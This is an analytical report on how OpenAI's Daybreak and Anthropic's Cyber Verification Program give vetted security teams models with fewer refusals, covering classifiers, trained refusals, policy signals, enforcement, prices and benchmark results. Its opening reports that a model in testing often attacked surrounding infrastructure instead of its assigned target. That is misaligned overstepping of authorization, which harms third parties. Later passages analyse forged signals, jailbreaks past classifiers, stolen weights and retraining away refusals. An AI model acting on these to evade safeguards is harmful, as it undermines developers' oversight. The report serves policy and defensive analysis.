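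Scope training teaches a model to stay within its authorization throughout a job. Refusals usually determine whether a job starts, but an agent with permission to attack one test server might take a shortcut through another company's machine an hour later. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards, for example, the model often targeted surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Variants trained to refuse less make this problem worse because they decline fewer steps. Training can counter this by rewarding the model for finishing the job only if every action stayed within the authorization. The trained model can still exceed its limits, so OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to isolate their agents and restrict the agents' permissions in software.

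### One model in two configurations

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights, so they have the same skills and the same trained refusals. They differ only in the safeguards around them. A hospital's security team and a hobbyist can therefore get very different help with an exploit from the same model.

The design works only if the model itself declines little of what vetted users need. Mythos 5 evidently meets this condition for some exploit work, given its success on ExploitBench. But GPT-5.6 Sol still declined nearly all of OpenAI's advanced requests under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI gives penetration testing of production systems as an example of what remained off limits, and it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to address this.

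The developer has to decide how much of the public's protection to put in the model's weights. If most of it is in a classifier, the developer can easily lift it for a vetted user, but anyone who gets past the classifier can use the model's full skill. The classifier therefore has to be very good, and Anthropic's wide safety margin on Fable 5 is one of the drawbacks of relying on it. If most of the protection is in the weights, a jailbreak has to overcome the model's own safeguards as well as any classifier.

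With Astra, OpenAI relied more on safeguards trained into the model's weights. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Trained refusals that withstand clever rewording will probably also block vetted users whose work requires what the model refuses. Stronger refusals in the general model therefore increase the need for a separate variant for those users.

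### A boundary the developer can set

A developer can avoid maintaining two models by training one to follow different policies depending on a signal s in its input. The training score also depends on s, so p in the earlier calculation becomes p(x, s), the share of requests like x that the policy for s disallows. The model can get a good score for complying with a request for an exploit under one signal and for declining the same request under another, and it learns both responses.

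OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to have a stricter setting that disallows most of the dual-use work its standard policy allows. The company doesn't describe the signal that turns this setting on. Astra's protections for teenagers probably also rely on a signal, because OpenAI trained the model to apply tighter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and the model has to get that information from somewhere. Astra also has a stricter setting for biology, in which it scored 0.977 for responding safely.

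In cybersecurity, OpenAI applies the stricter setting to accounts it assesses as higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context on those accounts. A separate part of the system card says that an account that reaches a risk threshold may undergo deeper automated review and sometimes manual review. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for flaws on a large scale can count against an account. OpenAI may respond by moving the account into "a more restrictive blocking configuration", which may or may not mean Astra's stricter boundary. Businesses that build on the API can label requests by end user, so OpenAI can act against one suspicious person instead of the whole application.

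The same enforcement can also restrict unvetted defenders. A freelance researcher who repeatedly asks about exploit chains looks much like an attacker, and could lose access to dual-use help that the standard setting allows. OpenAI recognizes that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work, and it may respond by prompting the user to apply for trusted access.

OpenAI loosens Astra's safeguards for vetted users through the misuse monitor, the classifier system that screens conversations. It doesn't describe using the adjustable boundary for this. For other users, the monitor restricts some dual-use work that the model itself doesn't refuse, such as large-scale vulnerability research by agents and developing exploit chains. Trusted access gives approved users a more permissive configuration of the monitor, which still blocks the most dangerous categories. This configuration was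 enough to let Astra write most of the proof-of-concept exploits in OpenAI's tests, so the model's standard trained boundary must already allow much of that work.

An older example leaves it unclear whether the model is ever told that a user is vetted. When OpenAI demonstrated the React exploit, it showed two possible responses for an ordinary GPT-5.5 user. Either a filter flagged the chat, or the model itself declined and suggested safer tests. With vetted access, the same model wrote the exploit. Relaxing the filter would explain why the chat was no longer flagged, but not why the model stopped declining. The model may decline on some attempts and comply on others, or OpenAI may also have been telling it that the user was approved.

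A developer could use the same method to train a looser setting for vetted users. This would be riskier than training a tighter one, because a forged signal to loosen safeguards would turn the public model into a security variant, while a forged signal to tighten them would only annoy the user. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. If the same rate applied to forged signals, and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The tests didn't measure resistance to forged signals, and OpenAI could prevent users from sending the signal at all, but a separate variant avoids the danger because the public model has no permissive setting to unlock.

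### Skills that training leaves out

All of these designs release or restrict abilities a model already has. Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on offensive security tasks, and no vetted tier can reverse the limit this places on the model. Even if a developer switched off every classifier around Opus 5 and got it to accept every request, a tester who needed a difficult exploit might still get code that doesn't work. In the three-factor formula for a useful answer, the first two probabilities would be 1 and the last would stay low.

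A model without offensive cybersecurity training still has some hacking skill. OpenAI observes that steady improvements in agents' general coding carry over directly to cybersecurity. The ability to trace data through a large program helps with both fixing and exploiting it. Anthropic still put a cyber classifier around Opus 5. Users can also get more out of a model with better tools and longer runs. OpenAI has seen existing models hack better when sophisticated tooling gives them more computation. A model's maximum skill is therefore hard to measure, and a failed test with simple tools may underestimate it.

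Withholding cybersecurity training limits misuse of the public model even if its filters fail, since a jailbreak can't produce an exploit that the model is unable to write. It also denies the skill to legitimate defenders. The developer can give it to them later only through another model, either a variant with further training or a more capable model such as Mythos.

### Testing, delay and side effects

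Each new set of weights needs its own tests. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber separately from GPT-5.6 Sol under its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for judging severe risks. Reusing Sol's result would have been unsafe because OpenAI had specifically trained the variant in attack skills. The variant had improved on tasks it was trained for but, like Sol, reached the High level for cybersecurity and stayed below Critical.

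Each model also needs some filters of its own. OpenAI trains and tunes some of its classifiers separately for each model because they read the model's internal activations, which differ between models. Testing for jailbreaks can also take a lot of computing power. One measured part of the automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 23 years of continuous use of a single chip, not counting the computation used by the attacking models. A variant with a narrower list of forbidden tasks may need less testing, but developers would still need to test the tasks that remain forbidden.

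When two configurations use the same model, one test of the model's capabilities can cover both, provided the testers lift the safeguards. The developer then has to check separately that the public configuration blocks what it should. If the safeguards are adjustable, the developer has to repeat that check at every setting and test whether users can change the setting themselves.

Separate training also takes time, so a security variant arrives after the general model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out on March 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9. Taking those as the launch dates of the general models gives these delays:

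| General model | Security variant | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March 5 | GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 14 | 40 days |
| GPT-5.5, late April | GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 7 | About 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 9 | GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 10 | 32 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | GPT-6 Cyber, November 5 | 63 days |

The variant that OpenAI trained mainly for permissiveness had the shortest delay, and the one with scope training and a Critical-level base had the longest. Four releases are too few to show that training caused the difference, since safety reviews and business decisions also affect launch timing. The delays affect which model customers get. In September, after Astra's release, the Daybreak Red alias still pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

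A developer can in principle launch a separately configured model on the same day as the general one, because it only has to change the settings, but it may choose to wait. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work on Astra to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

Further training can also damage skills that nobody meant to change, since the same weights serve every task. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber writes shorter, less detailed vulnerability reports, and a report that omits the cause of a flaw gives the software's maintainers more work. The variant also tends to use more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, which raises costs. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Lifting the safeguards around a single model has none of these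 side effects. A security team with access to the variant might reasonably keep GPT-5.6 Sol as well and use it to write up what the variant finds.

### If access leaks

Someone who steals a vetted account gets the same model access as its owner. With the first GPT-5.5-Cyber, the thief would get a model with roughly the skill of a public one but fewer refusals. With GPT-6 Cyber, the thief would get a specialist model built on a Critical-level model. Shao reported that OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-6 Cyber because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Mythos 5 poses a similar problem, because its users have the full skill of the underlying model without Fable's cyber safeguards. Astra's stricter setting doesn't add this risk, because a thief gains nothing from an account with more refusals.

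A developer can limit the damage by monitoring how customers use the model, but some customers have privacy arrangements that prevent this. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, under which the company doesn't keep a customer's requests. It was particularly concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and their purpose. A bank that can't let an outside company store its data might therefore not get the model even if it passes every identity check.

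Theft of the weights would be worse, because it would remove every filter and account check at once. A stolen copy of the model behind Fable 5 would behave like Mythos 5, and a stolen security variant would need no modification. A stolen copy of Astra would keep its trained refusals at first, but a capable thief could change what it refuses through further training, as OpenAI has done with its own variants. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved weights and restricts access to them inside the company.

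## Program rules on permitted use, enforcement and usage limits

A looser classifier or a more permissive model changes which of a vetted user's requests get an answer. Under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, approval barely changes what the user is permitted to do. It mostly adds conditions to the rules on enforcement (how the developer responds to a breach) and usage (how much work the user can run).

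### The usage policy still applies

Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies to all CVP members, and OpenAI set the same rule for its own policy when it launched Trusted Access in February. OpenAI also says in its current troubleshooting guide for Daybreak that usage-policy controls apply whether a system-level safeguard stops a request or the model declines it.

The ordinary policies don't ban security testing, so approval for an exemption gives no new right to someone who already has permission to test a system. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid breaching "another's system or property", which doesn't cover a company testing its own server. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse also requires malice or a lack of authorization. Anthropic said in an August 2025 update to its Usage Policy, eight months before the CVP began, that it supported looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's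 consent.

Approved members are more likely than ordinary customers to get an answer. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that new members check their access by asking for a proof of concept for a published React flaw, to be run only on their own machine. The usage policy doesn't forbid ordinary customers from doing the same. But OpenAI warns members that a refusal can mean their access isn't set up correctly, so it evidently expects approval to affect the answer.

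A change in OpenAI's wording could matter to red teams. In February it listed data exfiltration, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing as prohibited behavior. A red team that writes a harmless implant to imitate a criminal group is creating something very similar to malware. Under the current definition of cyber abuse, that work would be acceptable if the owner consented and the purpose was honest. OpenAI may have changed the rule or only described it better. The definition applies across its services, regardless of tier.

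OpenAI forbids users to circumvent its safeguards and has published no exception for people whom a safeguard blocks by mistake. An approved tester who uses a jailbreak to get past such a block therefore breaches the policy, even if the exploit is for the tester's own server. OpenAI tells members to contact support instead. Anthropic's September approval email directed recipients to a form for reporting false positives.

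### What Anthropic bans in every tier

Anthropic's list of examples includes denial of service, extortion, requests with stated malicious intent, large-scale wiping of data or devices, physical damage and election interference.

Defenders lose little from most of these bans. The ban on denial of service is an exception, because companies hire testers to flood their servers and see whether they stay up. Anthropic's list makes no exception for tests the server's owner has approved, so a team that needs such a test would probably need other tools. The ban on physical damage mostly concerns Specialized Access. A team testing a power grid could presumably show that an intruder can reach a transformer's controls, but would have to stop before damaging the transformer.

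The ban on stated malicious intent depends on what people write. A criminal can leave out the motive, but a red team may write in the attacker's voice as part of an exercise. A classifier could label the team's plan to "empty these accounts" as malicious even though the bank commissioned the exercise.

OpenAI's current Daybreak help page has no comparable list. It relies on the definition of cyber abuse, and OpenAI adds that Daybreak doesn't authorize work on systems that the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. At both companies, approval for security work doesn't lift the bans on other subjects. Anthropic says, for example, that its biology safeguards still apply to CVP members.

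### Enforcement for vetted users

Filters don't always match a program's rules. Once a user is approved, the filters let through more requests that the rules forbid and block fewer that the rules allow, as three invented requests show.

| Request | Do the rules permit it? | Ordinary account | Account vetted for exploit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit for the user's own server | Yes | Probably blocked | Probably answered |
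| The same exploit for a stranger's server | No | Probably blocked | Possibly answered, then reviewed |
| Ransomware with a payment demand | No | Blocked | Blocked |

The first two requests may have identical wording. The classifier blocks both for an ordinary account, so the developer rarely has to ask who owns the server. For a vetted account, the developer allows both and has to catch the second by other means, such as reviewing the logs. Enforcement therefore matters more for vetted users than for everyone else, because it has to catch some of the misuse that blocking would otherwise prevent.

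Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises vetted users milder treatment when their activity is flagged, such as an extra warning, a higher threshold for a ban or a call before closing their account. Anthropic has people review automated flags and may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI warns all users that they may lose access or face other penalties for breaking its rules.

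Members also have more rules to follow. In its September email, Anthropic limited the customer's approval to the use cases in the application and reserved the right to revoke it for anything outside them. A customer approved for bug bounty work could lose access by switching to a different kind of testing, even with the system owner's permission. Both companies restrict approved access to internal work by default. Anthropic removes organizations that use the program to serve customers without separate approval, though the same business could build an ordinary code-review product on Claude without joining the CVP.

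The published terms give vetted users different enforcement triggers rather than lighter enforcement, but enforcement may still be gentler in practice. Exploit development should prompt fewer reviews on an account approved for it than on other accounts, though this is only a reasonable guess because neither company publishes what triggers a review. A developer can also remove vetted access and leave the ordinary account open, a penalty between a warning and a ban. OpenAI does this when an individual's account security falls short of its requirements. The user loses Daybreak but keeps the ChatGPT account and its chats.

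### Exemptions for governments and researchers

Negotiated exceptions for governments have gone further than the vetted tiers by changing the rules themselves, not just what the software blocks. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it could adjust its usage restrictions by contract for carefully selected government agencies, for example to allow lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its prohibition on malicious cyber operations for those agencies.

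OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on November 20, 2026 have a similar clause. OpenAI may grant partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception covers only that partner and use, and may require written terms. OpenAI gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. A security firm could perhaps negotiate an exception, but OpenAI doesn't present Daybreak as one, and tells Daybreak members that its usage policies still apply.

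In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test AI systems in good faith. They argued that fear of losing an account discouraged useful research. They considered the companies' own access programs an inadequate substitute for this promise, partly because the programs were not independent of corporate incentives.

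The proposal concerned people who look for flaws in AI models, whereas most CVP and Daybreak members use the models to look for flaws in other software. The argument still applies to these members to some extent, because a testing team can't easily plan a three-week assessment around an account that the developer might close in the second week.

The main objection to an unconditional promise not to suspend accounts is that it would also protect a thief using a stolen account, who looks like an honest researcher until somebody investigates. A developer could promise something narrower, such as a quick review by a person and the return of access if the work proves to be authorized. OpenAI comes closest, since it lets all users appeal enforcement of its policies. But it also bans "unsolicited safety testing" of its services, the kind of research that the safe harbor was meant to protect.

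### Quotas and seats

Anthropic applies the same subscription usage rules to Mythos as to the publicly available Fable models, so approval for Mythos doesn't bring a larger allowance. The Pro plan includes no Mythos use, and approved researchers on it must buy usage credits. On Max and Ultra, Mythos and Fable share up to half of the weekly limit, so a maintainer who spends the week writing ordinary code with Fable may have little left for checking a vulnerability with Mythos.

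Anthropic also caps the number of approved users per organization at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, while Defense Access has no default limit. On Claude Console, the company's platform for API customers, every organization administrator counts toward the cap, so a firm with ten administrators could give Red Team Access to only 65 other people. An organization that exceeds its cap loses CVP access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. The two higher tiers accept only members of the team named in the application.

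These caps limit how many people could misuse the tools or have their accounts stolen. They do little to limit computing use, since one person can run many agents. A large testing company may find 75 seats too few, but a small team with a huge codebase will reach other limits first.

API customers face rate limits, which cap the tokens they can process each minute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, the limit for that model starts at 500,000 tokens per minute and rises automatically with a customer's usage and spending, up to 40 million. OpenAI's *Compare models* gives a range of 1 million to 40 million for the company's general flagship, so a new customer's limit is half as high on the cyber model, while a very large customer's is the same on both. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a higher rate limit among the benefits of approval.

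### Prices

A rough calculation shows whether speed or cost is likely to limit a user first. Suppose a company wants a model to read 10 million lines of code, at ten tokens per line, and write 5 million tokens of analysis. Reading the 100 million tokens takes 200 minutes at the lowest rate limit for GPT-5.6-Cyber and two and a half minutes at the highest. The table gives the cost on four OpenAI models, using OpenAI's September price list and the price it set for GPT-6 Cyber in November. The costs exclude discounts for cached text and surcharges for very long prompts.

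| Model | Access with fewer refusals | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Blue or Red | $4 | $20 | $500 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Red | $12.50 | $75 | $1,625 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Red | $10 | $50 | $1,250 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red, with separate approval | $20 | $100 | $2,500 |

OpenAI charges the underlying model's normal price for Daybreak Blue. The cyber models cost considerably more. GPT-5.6-Cyber costs 3.25 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for this job, and the real difference is probably larger because GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens. OpenAI also doesn't offer batch processing on GPT-6 Cyber, which is its discounted service for work that can wait, such as an overnight scan.

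A serious search for flaws involves reading much of the code repeatedly. Having GPT-5.6-Cyber read all of it fifty times would take about a week at the lowest rate limit and cost $62,500 for the input alone, although OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text. A customer who spends that much would probably also move up to a higher rate limit, so cost is likely to restrict a long search more than the rate limit does.

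### Credits and free scans

Both companies have paid for some defenders' computing through separate grants. In February, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That would pay for about 6,000 jobs the size of the one above if run on GPT-5.6-Cyber, or 20,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. It had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security groups through Project Glasswing.

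These grants help people whose main problem is cost and who may not need a vetted tier. Since August, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Anthropic bills the scans as ordinary token use, with no add-on. Users receive findings and suggested patches, but can't prompt the model directly to write an exploit. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

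### Which work depends on the budget

The effect of a larger budget depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed:

expected useful answers = (B / c) × q

In the three-factor formula from the first section, B is the budget, c is the average cost of an attempt, and q is the chance that an attempt gives a useful answer. Credits raise B. The classifier and the choice of model mostly affect q, and the choice of model also affects c.

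Looking for unknown flaws in a large codebase depends heavily on B. OpenAI describes such research as forming and testing hypotheses, tracing how components interact, and reproducing unexpected behavior. Most attempts find nothing, so a team that can make twice as many should find more flaws, though not necessarily twice as many once it has found the easy ones. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to identify over 400 vulnerabilities that can lead to privilege escalation in one operating system kernel. A small allowance would hardly have supported a search that large. Difficult exploits can also require long runs, as the 600-turn trials on ExploitBench suggest.

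The outcome of a single blocked question depends on q. Suppose an analyst investigating a break-in needs to know what a piece of malware does. The answer might cost less than a dollar, but a million dollars in credits wouldn't help if the classifier blocks the file every time. If the model declines only on some attempts, trying again may work, but repeated attempts could look like an effort to get around the safeguards. The analyst needs a changed classifier setting or a different model.

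The formula also shows when a cyber model is worth its price. GPT-5.6-Cyber costs 3.25 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for the same number of tokens, so q must rise by more than that to lower the cost of each useful answer. It very likely does for OpenAI's advanced requests, since Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0% of them and the variant completed 95.0%. For work such as code review, Sol may already succeed more than 31% of the time. If so, q can't rise 3.25-fold without exceeding 1, and the general model gives more useful answers for the money. A team might still pay for the variant if a particular flaw is urgent enough.

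Some defenders are limited more by staff time than by their computing budget. Anthropic noted in October that finding flaws was easier than ever and that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities, but that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Claude Security requires a person to review and approve every patch. A free scan could give an open-source project with two volunteers more findings than they can check in a month, and a larger usage allowance would only add to their backlog.

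## Developers' tests of the same requests at different access levels

A developer can measure how much approval helps users by sending the same requests to its models at several access levels and counting how many the models carry out at each level. OpenAI published such a test in August 2026, when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, and a wider set of comparisons in November with GPT-6 Cyber.

### The completion-rate test

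OpenAI's August test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measured how often each model responded to requests instead of declining. The requests involved advanced security work, including exploit chains, authentication bypass (getting into a system without valid credentials) and privilege escalation. Every model ran at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

| Model | Access | Completion rate |
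|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, system-level safeguards removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On these requests, customers approved for Blue got almost nothing that ordinary customers didn't. Red helped a great deal, but how much depended on the model variant. GPT-5.5-Cyber still declined more than 40% of the requests, although OpenAI had trained the model's first version mainly to be permissive. Refusals at that rate would disrupt most long jobs. On a job with five such requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber would answer all five about 6% of the time and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 77%, assuming each answer is independent of the others.

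OpenAI counted responses, so an exploit that crashes on the first run would apparently count the same as one that works. The test also has no comparison set of requests that a model should refuse even for a vetted user, such as ransomware with a payment demand. A model that agreed to everything would score 100%, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.6-Cyber was right to decline the 5% of requests that it did. OpenAI also designed and ran the test and sells the model that scored highest, but a slightly favorable choice of requests would not explain the gap between 2% and 95%.

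### Which safeguard blocked the requests

The completion rate covers the first two factors in the three-factor formula, passing the classifier and getting the model to comply. Removing the classifier from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the rate by half a percentage point. Changing the model then raised it by another 93 points, so Sol's trained refusals were the main obstacle to completion.

We can learn very little about the classifier from the half-point difference. OpenAI's announcement didn't give the number of requests, but on a set of 400, half a point would be two requests. More importantly, Sol would have declined 98% of the requests anyway, so the score would be the same whether the classifier blocked a quarter of those or nearly all of them. The results only suggest that about three quarters of the few requests Sol was willing to answer also got past the classifier (1.5 / 2.0).

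OpenAI didn't report a score for GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the standard classifier, which would have settled the question. If the classifier let through 75% of the requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber would complete about 71% of the full set. If it let through 10%, the model would complete 9.5%, and removing the classifier would add more than 85 points. The 93-point gain from changing the model may therefore depend on OpenAI having already removed the classifier.

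A developer that can change only one of the two can work out which to choose. Let c be the share of requests that pass the classifier, m the share that the current model complies with, and m′ the share that a less-refusing variant would comply with. Suppose too that the classifier passes the same share whatever the model would do. The completion rates are then:

- with no change: c × m
- with the classifier removed: m
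- with the variant behind the old classifier: c × m′

Removing the classifier is better when m exceeds c × m′. If the variant complies with nearly everything, this simplifies to m > c, so the developer should loosen whichever safeguard lets fewer requests through. On OpenAI's August requests, m was 2.0% and m′ was 95.0%, so removing the classifier would have been better only if the classifier let through fewer than about 2.1% of requests.

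The order reverses for work that the model rarely refuses but the classifier usually blocks. Suppose 10% of requests for a certain kind of malware analysis pass the classifier and the model complies with 90% of those, so the analyst gets an answer 9% of the time. Removing the classifier would raise that to 90%, whereas keeping it and using a variant that never refuses would raise it only to 10%. An organization doing this work would gain a lot from Blue and might not need Red.

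### OpenAI's paired examples

OpenAI has also published individual requests with the answers they received at different access levels. In the React example from its May announcement, approval was enough to get the proof of concept from GPT-5.5, but running it against a live system required GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The second step matters most for the administrator in the first section, because the server that needs checking is live. Testing on a practice server shows that the exploit works, but not whether the company's own server is vulnerable. But in OpenAI's example, the user didn't say who owned the live system, and GPT-5.5 offered to help plan checks of systems the user owned. An administrator who explained that the server belonged to their company might have got more help from the ordinary model.

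Of the four configurations that OpenAI compared on the Keychain request in August, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The same must be true of at least 34.2% of the requests in the completion-rate test, because GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them and the other three configurations completed 57.3%, 2.0% and 1.5% (95.0 − 57.3 − 2.0 − 1.5 = 34.2).

These examples are useful mainly for showing what a refusal looks like at each level. OpenAI chose them to explain its products and published one answer for most configurations. A model can comply with a request on one attempt and decline it on the next, so the examples don't show how often a security team would get the same result.

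### Both patterns in GPT-6 Astra

The November tests are more informative about the classifier because they include work that the general model itself did not refuse. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language review of the launch, collects the scores from OpenAI's charts and system card. Five of the tests compared GPT-6 Astra under standard safeguards, Astra with reduced refusals, and GPT-6 Cyber, a variant built on Astra.

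| Test | Task | Astra, standard | Astra, reduced refusals | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 0.0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's version | Exploit recently published flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine | 0.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| Web penetration testing | Find flaws in web applications without their source code | 0.0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
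| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineer a binary and meet all six goals | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| RemoteExploitBench | Use a known flaw to attack a remote target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |

In the first four tests, most of the gain came from relaxing the safeguards around the general model, Astra. On ExploitGym, for example, relaxing them added 42.4 points, and switching to GPT-6 Cyber added another 6.1. OpenAI relaxes Astra's safeguards for vetted users through its misuse monitor, so these results follow the same pattern as the hypothetical malware example. A customer with reduced refusals on Astra could already do most of what GPT-6 Cyber could do on these tests.

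RemoteExploitBench shows the opposite pattern. OpenAI installed applications with known flaws, such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, in a controlled environment and had each model attack them remotely. According to Park, Astra refused every task even with reduced refusals. GPT-6 Cyber's only failure was an exploit that it couldn't get to work remotely, so it evidently refused nothing. If each model tried each task once, one failure at a score of 94.7% means there were only 19 tasks. With so few, GPT-6 Cyber's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 75% and 99%, but the difference from Astra's zero is certainly real.

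The two patterns probably reflect how much each task resembles an attack on somebody else. In ExploitGym the agent works on code it has been given, whereas a remote target could belong to anyone. GPT-5.5 had responded similarly to the May requests, writing the exploit for a vetted user but refusing to run it on a live system. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, which probably contributed to the patterns. If resemblance to an attack is the reason, a penetration tester can do much of the preparation with the general model but needs the variant for work on a client's running systems.

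Standard access can score zero on these tasks even if the monitor allows some requests, because the tasks take many steps and one block can end the whole attempt. A user who needs only one answer from the middle of such a task may get it.

OpenAI's charts call the relaxed configuration "GPT-6 Astra (Daybreak Blue)", but Park found in the company's developer documentation that using it requires approval for Red. An ordinary Blue customer would therefore get the ExploitGym result in the first column. OpenAI said at the November launch that it would give more organizations and individual researchers an early version of Blue access to Astra. Judging by these scores, that could help defenders more than the new GPT-6 Cyber variant does, since Blue admits many more people than the separate approval for Cyber.

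### Separating willingness from skill

*ExploitGym* (2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks drawn from real flaws in popular software. The agent gets the vulnerable code, a written description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has to do work that is harder than finding the flaw, which is to turn a crash into control of the program by building an exploit that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have. The scores count both refusals and unsuccessful attempts as failures.

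OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Cyber as 51% better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on this benchmark, with a score of 48.5% against 32.1%. Park points out that much of the improvement came from the newer base model, because Astra with reduced refusals already scored 42.4%. That accounts for 10.3 of the 16.4 points gained.

GPT-6 Cyber's remaining 6.1-point lead could come from greater skill or fewer refusals. If the two models were equally skilled, Astra would produce the whole gap by refusing about one task in eight (1 − 42.4 / 48.5 = 12.6%). OpenAI also ran a harder version of ExploitGym with standard defenses switched on, such as placing a program's memory at random addresses. Astra scored 29.7% on it and GPT-6 Cyber scored 36.9%. Refusals alone would explain that gap only if Astra refused about one task in five. Stronger defenses on the target would not obviously make Astra refuse more often, so at least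 some of the difference is probably skill.

GPT-6 Cyber's advantage in skill is fairly small, though, and doesn't appear on every test. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines, the variant scored 87.0% and Astra 85.4%. On FrontierCyber, the security firm Irregular's set of 288 challenges on real software and hardware, Astra solved 96 and GPT-6 Cyber 90, a difference that could easily be chance. The variant also kept its general programming ability, scoring 83.0% on a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with Astra's 83.2%.

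Results for the previous generation were also mixed. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. On CyberGym, another vulnerability benchmark, they scored 85.6% and 81.8%. The larger gap on ExploitGym would make sense if GPT-5.5 had refused some of the exploit tasks, but OpenAI had also made the June version more skilled, and it's impossible to tell the two causes apart from these scores.

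The June figures also can't be compared with later ones to measure progress between models, because OpenAI had switched to a new implementation of ExploitGym by August. GPT-5.5-Cyber's June score of 39.5% is higher than the 32.1% later reported for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did better when OpenAI ran both models on the new implementation.

Two of OpenAI's August tests involved similar work but produced opposite rankings. In one, the models received the current release of an open-source project and had to write proof-of-concept exploits with the greatest possible impact and a technical account of their findings. OpenAI graded the severity of what they found and how accurately they described it. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributed this to the variant's specialized training.

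In the other test, Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing, an agent got an open-ended instruction to find flaws in a codebase with at least one known flaw. It earned points for finding severe flaws that someone could act on, producing a working proof of concept and writing a good report. Sol scored highest, and the variant apparently lost points for its shorter reports. Both models improved on GPT-5.5-Cyber. A red team that has to demonstrate the worst possible outcome would probably prefer the variant, while a maintainer who has to understand and repair the flaw may be better off with the general model.

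The ExploitBench results from August suggest that Sol does not always refuse advanced work. The benchmark is harder than ExploitGym because protections such as V8's sandbox stay on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. With only Daybreak Blue access, Sol still outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard 300 turns and used fewer tokens per solved task. Sol's lead was smaller at 600 turns, which suggests that GPT-5.6-Cyber works more slowly but eventually gets some of the same results.

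Sol declined 98% of the requests in the completion-rate test, many of which concerned exploit development, but it could hardly have led on ExploitBench if it had refused that many of the tasks there. A benchmark task comes with a prepared environment and a defined target, whereas a chat request may contain only a sentence or two. That difference may have made Sol more willing to do the benchmark tasks, though OpenAI hasn't tested this explanation. Either way, the 2.0% completion rate doesn't represent all exploit development under Blue. A researcher who gives Sol a contained laboratory setup might get much more help than that rate suggests.

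OpenAI also reports that Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Since Sol can carry out a complex attack, it must often have been able to help competently with the requests it refused in the August test. A developer can therefore give vetted users much more help with work like this by changing what the model refuses, even without teaching it anything new.

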